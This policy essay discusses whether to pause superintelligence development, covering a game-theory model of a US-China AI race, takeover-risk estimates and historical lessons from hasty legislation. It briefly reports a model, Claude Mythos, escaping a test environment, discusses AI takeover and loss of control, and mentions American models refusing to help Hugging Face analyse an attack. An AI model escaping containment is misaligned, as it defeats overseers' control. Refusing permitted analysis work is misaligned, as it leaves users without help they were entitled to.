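*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual objection to a moratorium, which is that every country does better by continuing, whatever the others do. It models two superpowers, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

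A country receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely. *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing. If people lose control of superintelligence, both countries receive −*C*. A *C* of 3 means that this catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none.

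If the rival pauses, a country prefers to pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

Here *P* is the country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *s* is the chance that a racing winner stays in control, or 0.85. *B* is the advantage from racing. It equals (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the technology is. If the rival races, a country still prefers to pause when

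*C* ≥ (*sW* / (1 − *s*)) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

The table gives the lowest *C* at which a country pauses when *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Country's chance of winning if both choose alike | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (laggard) | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 50% (equal rivals) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% (frontrunner) | 0.4 | 4.3 |

When the frontrunner has a 73 percent chance of winning and the laggard has 27 percent, their choices depend on *C*. If *C* is 1, the laggard races and the frontrunner races in response. If *C* is 3, each country pauses only if it expects the other to pause. If *C* is 5, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. So two selfish countries can both want a moratorium if they fear a catastrophe enough.

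A very large lead creates a new problem. If the frontrunner's chance is 95 percent, it can reasonably pause even when the laggard races. But the laggard will use the pause to catch up unless *C* is at least 3.9.

These results depend heavily on what the model means by a pause. Between equal rivals, a country that pauses while the other races still has an 18 percent chance of winning, so it is more like a careful developer than a country that has shut down its training runs. Suppose instead that a pausing country can't win against a racing one. If its rival races, a country then always does better by racing too, however bad the catastrophe would be, because the rival's project exposes both countries to the same danger anyway. Two equal rivals would still keep a mutual pause if *C* was above about 2.3, but neither would stop alone. A mutual pause would therefore depend on each country being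 able to verify that the other had stopped.

The model also assumes that a pause removes the whole risk. If it cut the risk only from 15 to 10 percent, the cost at which two equal rivals keep a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to about 2.5. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model simplifies in other ways, since a real race takes place over years, more than two countries may join it, and a president facing an election may not choose what is best for the country.

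Leaders' beliefs about *C* matter more than its true value. The paper cites President Biden's 2023 order and the Bletchley summit as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but Trump had revoked the order more than 15 months before the paper appeared. In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which in the model's terms means he thinks *W* is close to 1. He also calls the warnings a hoax, so he would probably race.

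### Where the US-China talks stand

Trump made that speech the week Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington. He dismissed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Yet on September 25, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced the AI incident channel and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. In its statement, China called it by the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

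Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what a developer may train or gives inspectors access to a data center. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had called that week for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The talks could still help if both governments fear a catastrophe but don't trust each other, because then each would stop if it believed the other would. A shared account of a serious incident could also make both governments more afraid. But if one government thinks winning is worth the risk, better communication won't change its choice.

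The Sanders-Casar bill would make international agreements against superintelligence official American policy, but its domestic pause would take effect without one. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, object to pausing without an agreement. An agreement between just the United States and China would cover most of the relevant computers. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent.

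### How much a long slowdown might lower the risk

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated how much political will could reduce the chance that AI takes control from people. In the weakest of his four main plans, the leading company doesn't take the danger very seriously in practice, but ten to thirty of its employees do, and they get about 3 percent of its computing power for safety work. He put the risk of takeover under this plan at about 45 percent. In the strongest plan, Plan A, governments reach an international agreement that mostly ends the race, slow development for perhaps ten years and invest heavily in safety. He first put the risk under Plan A at 7 percent and later at 19 percent.

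If the 45 percent still holds, his revision means that moving from the weakest plan to the strongest would lower the risk of takeover by 26 percentage points instead of 38. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and they don't isolate the effect of a pause, because Plan A includes better security and much more safety research as well as extra time. Still, he is well informed and thinks a long slowdown would help enormously, and he puts the chance of a takeover even with one at about one in five.

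*AI 2040: Plan A* describes this kind of coordinated slowdown, and its title suggests how long one might have to last. An agreement that ran from 2027 to 2040 would have to survive three American presidential elections. Even if it slowed the improvement in methods from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 200-fold over those 13 years. Governments would therefore have to keep tightening the limits on computation as the original alarm faded.

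### The case against stopping

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, calls a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs. Casar answers that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Researchers could keep using released models and train specialised ones below the threshold, but they couldn't do work that requires a more capable general model.

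About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the population. Suppose, as a generous estimate of those benefits, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. If we count only people alive now, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, and a ten-year delay when it lowers the risk by more than about 7.5 points. Greenblatt's 26 points are well above both thresholds if a takeover is as bad as extinction. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the whole risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12 percent. By their estimate, even removing all of that risk would justify a delay of only about two months.

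A ban could also concentrate power. The department would decide which companies got a charter, and a president could reward friendly ones. Companies with released models could keep selling them while newcomers waited. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would largely decide who in the world may use advanced chips. Baker and colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse, because any government that wanted to control its citizens or rivals could use a system that monitors every large data center. Without limits, though, power could go to the first company or government to build a superintelligence it could control. A ban makes sense on these grounds only if courts and legislatures can restrain the officials who enforce it more easily than they could restrain that company or government.

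Cheating on a treaty becomes more rewarding when other countries comply, because even a slow secret project can get ahead of countries that have stopped. But the project's staff have to keep quiet. If 200 people work on it and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the project has an 87 percent chance of being exposed that year. In a country where informers and their families face severe punishment, each person's chance might be 0.1 percent, which would lower the project's chance of exposure to 18 percent. A treaty could therefore restrain an open society better than a closed one, unless inspectors can count the AI chips themselves.

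A pause may also end before anyone learns how to make superintelligence safe. Much safety research consists of experiments on the most capable models, so a rule against modifying them could delay the work the pause is meant to allow. Researchers could use the time to study existing models more closely, but nobody knows whether methods that work on those models would work on a superintelligence.

The proposals differ on when development may resume. Under the Future of Life Institute's statement, it could resume only after there was scientific agreement and public support. MIRI's treaty would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, companies could apply to build more capable models as soon as the department had its staff and rules, even if nobody knew how to control a superintelligence. The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence would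 remain, but the department could enforce it only if it recognised a superintelligence before the company finished building it.

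## How measures adopted in haste go wrong

Governments would probably need years to negotiate a treaty on superintelligence, and critics could use that time to find its faults. A law that Congress passed in the weeks after an AI disaster would get much less scrutiny, so it might do nothing about the danger or even make it worse.

### Why governments overreact

The political scientist Moshe Maor studies policies that do too much or come too soon. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes costs on society without enough benefit to make up for them. The costs and benefits can be real or only perceived, so people may agree on what a law did and still disagree about whether it was an overreaction.

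*Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) attributes overreaction mostly to officials' overconfidence in their intuitions. *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (Maor, 2021) adds that leaders sometimes overreact on purpose, largely when they are vulnerable to voters. They may want to please the public or look well informed.

Voters also give leaders a reason to prefer visible measures. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage.

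A politician who has to act this month will also tend to pick a proposal that is already written and would have stopped the last event. In December 2001 a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his shoes. American airports later made passengers take off their shoes at security, a rule that lasted almost 19 years, until 2025.

*Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies* (2002) compares how Western European countries regulated dangerous dogs. It finds that a single bite could force politicians to respond, but each country's institutions still influenced how they responded.

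### Four responses to a shock

If haste by itself produced bad policy, the fastest responses should have the worst results. Four well-known cases don't fit that pattern.

| Response | Time after the shock | Main requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, United States, 2002 | 5 weeks | Companies test their financial controls and auditors check them | Reporting seems to have improved, but the net benefit is unclear |
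| Dangerous Dogs Act, Britain, 1991 | 10 weeks | Ban on listed types of fighting dog | More attacks overall |
| Drug law, United States, 1962 | 12 weeks | Companies prove that a drug works before selling it | Over 1,000 ineffective products identified, but fewer new drugs |
| Nuclear rules after Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | 14 months | Better training, control rooms and emergency plans | Fewer emergency shutdowns, but higher costs and more use of coal |

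Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the telephone company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had hidden billions of dollars in costs. Only three members voted against the final bill. In 2005 the law professor Roberta Romano called its main provisions "quack corporate governance". One of them banned auditors from selling consulting services to companies they audit. Romano argued that campaigners had promoted the provisions for years and that Congress had adopted them with little debate, even though most existing research suggested they wouldn't work.

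The act was also expensive. The regulator expected the new checks on financial controls to cost an average company about $91,000 a year, but a 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies put the first-year cost at $4.4 million per company. Regulators replaced the costliest auditing standard in 2007, and Congress exempted small companies in 2010. In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies and found that costs had fallen over time and financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that researchers couldn't show that the act had caused the improvement. They judged its net benefit to society unclear, a much milder verdict than Romano's.

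Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act has a worse reputation. Parliament passed it after a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford in May 1991. The act bans certain types of dog regardless of how the individual dog behaves. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) notes that the High Court later called it "a notoriously ill-conceived statute". The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Controlling dangerous dogs* (2018) reports that a review five years after the act passed found no significant fall in bites, and that yearly hospital admissions for dog attacks rose by 81 percent between 2005 and 2017.

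The government replied that nobody knew how many attacks there would have been without the ban. The committee found this unconvincing, but a rise in total attacks doesn't show that the ban failed for the dogs it covered. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, James McNally agreed that bites and deaths from the banned types had fallen, even though total deaths from attacks had risen. This is probably because people who wanted an aggressive dog bought a legal one. In London in 2015–16, about 80 percent of the dogs that police seized for being dangerously out of control were legal types.

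The government repeated the approach at the end of 2023 by adding the XL Bully, a large and previously legal type of dog, to the list. According to the Animal Sentience Committee's *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act*, officials first estimated that Britain had 10,000 of these dogs, but owners registered more than 50,000. Countryfile's *Two years on* reports that recorded offences involving dangerous dogs rose by 4 percent in 2024, so this ban has not brought an obvious improvement either.

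The American drug law of 1962 passed almost as quickly and is usually considered a success. The sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept it off the American market. Newspapers told her story in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed the law in October.

Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and had a bill ready. Its best-known rule required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it. The rule wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative, but it dealt with a more general problem that the hearings had exposed. When the FDA applied the new standard to about 3,400 existing products, it found more than 1,000 ineffective. The main evidence against the law is Peltzman's finding that far fewer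 new drugs appeared after it passed, though the number had started to fall before 1962.

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission investigated and blamed poor training, procedures and attitudes more than faulty equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then based many of its new rules on that finding. Emergency shutdowns of reactors fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s, though the industry's own inspections also contributed.

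But reactors became slower and more expensive to build, and stricter inspections caused harm that the regulator wasn't responsible for. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority closed two large nuclear plants over safety problems and burned more coal instead. Edson Severnini found in 2017 that babies born afterwards in the most polluted nearby areas weighed about 5 percent less.

The dog law and the drug law took about the same time to pass, so speed doesn't explain why the drug law did better. Congress had spent more than two years investigating the drug industry before thalidomide became news, while Parliament had hardly any data on which dogs bite. The drug law also set a general standard and left the FDA to apply it, so it could cover drugs that hadn't been invented yet. The dog law named particular types of dog, so owners could switch to others. Sarbanes-Oxley falls between the two, because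 its first version was costly but regulators could fix it.

Four famous cases can't prove much. Meyer warns in *Theorising Over- and Under-Reaction in International Public Policy* that people often identify overreactions in hindsight, and that reacting too little can do just as much harm. Hindsight makes a government that did nothing after a false alarm look wise, even if it was only lucky.

### How the same mistakes could happen with AI

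The most likely mistake is to address the wrong danger. Claude Mythos was good at hacking and had also escaped a test environment, but Trump's order of June 2026 dealt only with hacking. A frightened legislature could make the same mistake if most of the finished proposals are about dangers other than losing control of AI. By one campaigner's count, about 7 percent of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI raised loss of control, and fewer than 1 percent raised extinction or anything comparable. The limits on data centers that voters passed in November don't prevent loss of control either, since a company can train the same model somewhere else.

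A hasty law can also lock in definitions that soon go out of date. If the European Union had rushed through the 2021 draft of its AI Act, the law would have had no rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared the following year. Thresholds for training compute become less effective as methods improve, and they miss models that gain ability by using more computation on each answer.

Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. Within a week of the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorised military force against those responsible, in a resolution with about 60 words of operative text. Presidents of both parties later used it against groups that didn't exist in 2001. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed how much power an official can gain over an AI company in one afternoon. Commerce then chose which organisations got access back first. After a disaster, a government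 could go further and take over the leading AI companies. Leicht warns in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that nationalising AI hastily on security grounds could concentrate power permanently. Rules with high fixed costs can instead concentrate power in large companies. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, cost small companies proportionally more than large ones.

Strict rules for careful developers can push work to less careful ones, as the safety rules for reactors pushed the Tennessee Valley towards coal. When American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack, its staff turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download. If Congress greatly delayed American models or made them much more likely to refuse requests, more customers would probably do the same. The developers who gained those customers might test their models less and would be outside American law. This objection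 is stronger against national rules than against an international agreement that covers the main developers.

Finally, a bad law gives opponents an argument against the next one. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, mostly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The governor signed it with reservations and asked legislators to fix it before it took effect. In December 2025, Trump cited it as an example of harmful regulation in his order against state AI laws and claimed that it might force models to give false answers. The law wasn't aimed at loss of control, but the order threatened states that wanted safety rules too. A successful law could also give opponents an argument, because people who see no disaster may conclude that they never needed the law.

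### Three arguments for caution

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, takes superintelligence fairly seriously, but thinks governments in a hurry will adopt bad rules and then keep them. The historical cases partly support him. Coates and Srinivasan found Sarbanes-Oxley almost intact after a decade of criticism, and Britain has extended its dog law instead of replacing it. Ball also considers the US government too incompetent and self-serving to trust with broad powers over AI, so he wants much stronger evidence of danger before it intervenes.

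Doing nothing can also cause lock-in. AI companies gain money, lobbyists and customers who depend on them, so the same rule may be harder to pass in two years. The permanent limits on state laws that some companies want would also be a form of lock-in. But Ball disagrees with people who want strong measures mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, which is also the main issue in the dispute over delay. He thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, so he gives more weight to the harm from a bad law.

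Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries instead that advocacy can produce the opposite of what advocates want, which he calls "pessimization". When campaigners raise the alarm without a concrete proposal, people may respond by competing. Fears about AGI helped create two competitors in the race to build it. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with AGI, and several of its employees left to found Anthropic, partly over safety.

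The best reply to Ngo is that campaigners had almost nothing specific to ask of legislators in 2015, but now have bills, a draft treaty and tested ways to audit companies. A president who hears that superintelligence will be immensely powerful may still decide to build it first, and Trump talks as if he already has. Ngo's argument is therefore a weak reason for campaigners to keep quiet, though it does give them good reason to explain why winning the race wouldn't protect the winner.

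Anton Leicht argues that political conditions matter more than the details of any proposal. He expects AGI to disrupt politics before superintelligence arrives. Mass job losses could lead to crackdowns on AI or welfare policies that governments can't afford, and countries without access to the best models might start conflicts. He thinks politicians will take superintelligence policy seriously only after that disruption, and that specific rules drafted now mostly won't fit by then. He would rather work on softening job losses, sharing access between countries and teaching governments about AI, so that they can decide calmly later.

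Leicht assumes that a significant period separates AGI from superintelligence, and he says his argument doesn't apply if AI improves itself very rapidly. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed makes that assumption less reliable. Leicht also accepts that a shock might come too late for governments to build the capacity to respond. Some measures are compatible with both his approach and an earlier start. For example, an office that reads companies' incident reports would help officials learn about AI, whatever rules they later adopt.

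Waiting can also make a measure more harmful. The Animal Sentience Committee criticised the evidence for the XL Bully ban, but it also found that the delay in banning the dogs increased the harm to them. Similarly, if a government waits to restrict a type of AI, far more people and businesses may depend on it by then.

### Acting now or waiting

Suppose a measure reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it works and increases it by 5 points if it backfires. If *q* is the chance that it backfires, the average reduction in points is

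10(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 10 − 15*q*

The measure reduces the risk on average as long as *q*, the chance that it backfires, is below two-thirds. If *q* is 40 percent, the average reduction is 4 points. So a substantial chance of backfire is not enough reason to reject a measure. But the result depends on how much harm a backfire does. If a backfire added 15 points of risk instead of 5, the average benefit at 40 percent would be zero.

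Suppose another year of work would lower the chance of backfire from 40 to 20 percent. The improved measure would reduce the risk by 7 points, but only if it arrived before the point of no return. Waiting is better only if the measure would still be more than four-sevenths (57 percent) as likely to arrive in time. In the simple model used earlier for delays, an extra year multiplies the chance of arriving in time by 2^(−1/*m*), where *m* is the median number of years until the point of no return. The table shows the average reduction in risk for a measure that would have arrived in time without the extra year.

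| Median deadline | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 years | 4.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 6 years | 4.0 points | 6.2 points |

Waiting a year is worthwhile if the median deadline is more than about 15 months away, provided that politicians stay interested and the measure improves enough. With a two-year median, if there is only a 70 percent chance that politicians would still pass the measure a year later, waiting reduces the risk by 3.5 points, which is less than acting now would. With the same median, acting now is also slightly better if the extra year lowers the chance of backfire only to 30 percent, even if politicians are certain to stay interested.

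Legislators could also pass the measure now and correct it later. Suppose a review catches half of all backfires early enough to cancel their harm. With a 40 percent chance of backfire, the average reduction then rises from 4 to 5 points. That is about as good as waiting a year with a two-year median, and it doesn't depend on politicians staying interested.

### Ways to limit the damage

Whittlestone recommends drafting regulation that isn't politically possible yet, so that it is ready if an AI incident changes the politics. Kefauver's drug bill shows how well this can work. But Romano criticized Congress for using ready-made proposals in Sarbanes-Oxley, and the AI Kill Switch Act, though ready in time, may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Drafters should therefore check a bill against several imagined incidents, including one in which a model escapes during a test and another in which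 nobody is hurt. For each incident, they could ask what the bill would have required, of whom, and by when.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Congress put one on 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, but it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A sunset can also end a measure that its supporters still want, as when the federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years. An AI law with a three-year limit might expire just as the most dangerous models arrived, and companies could wait for that date. Sunsets suit emergency powers and limits on state laws better than they suit reporting duties, because emergency powers and limits on state laws could do the most harm if they became permanent.

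Lawmakers can also let an agency update the technical details. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold for systemic risk without a new law. This works only if the agency can lower a threshold as well as raise it, which the FRONTIER Act wouldn't allow. Letting an agency decide gives more power to whoever appoints its leaders. Requiring officials to publish their evidence before a change, and letting courts review it, would make it harder for a president to favour a friendly company.

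Scheduled reviews are the easiest remedy to pass, but governments can easily ignore them. California's SB 53 has a state department recommend updates to its definitions every year, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them. British officials received repeated warnings about their dog law. The 2018 committee asked for an independent review of the evidence, and research that the government published in 2021 recommended better records of dog attacks. A taskforce then stalled and had to reconvene in 2025, and in the meantime ministers banned another type of dog without adequate data. UK Parliament's *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 (Amendment) Bill* (2025) would require ministers to consult the public and publish data on deaths before they ban any more types.

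That bill links a review to a decision, and an AI law could do the same. For example, Congress could make an emergency power lapse if the responsible department didn't publish its review on time. But reviewers also need data. Nobody in Britain has to report a dog bite, so after more than 30 years officials still can't say which types of dog bite most often. The first reviewers of an AI law passed in 2027 could lack data too, unless companies had to report incidents from the start.
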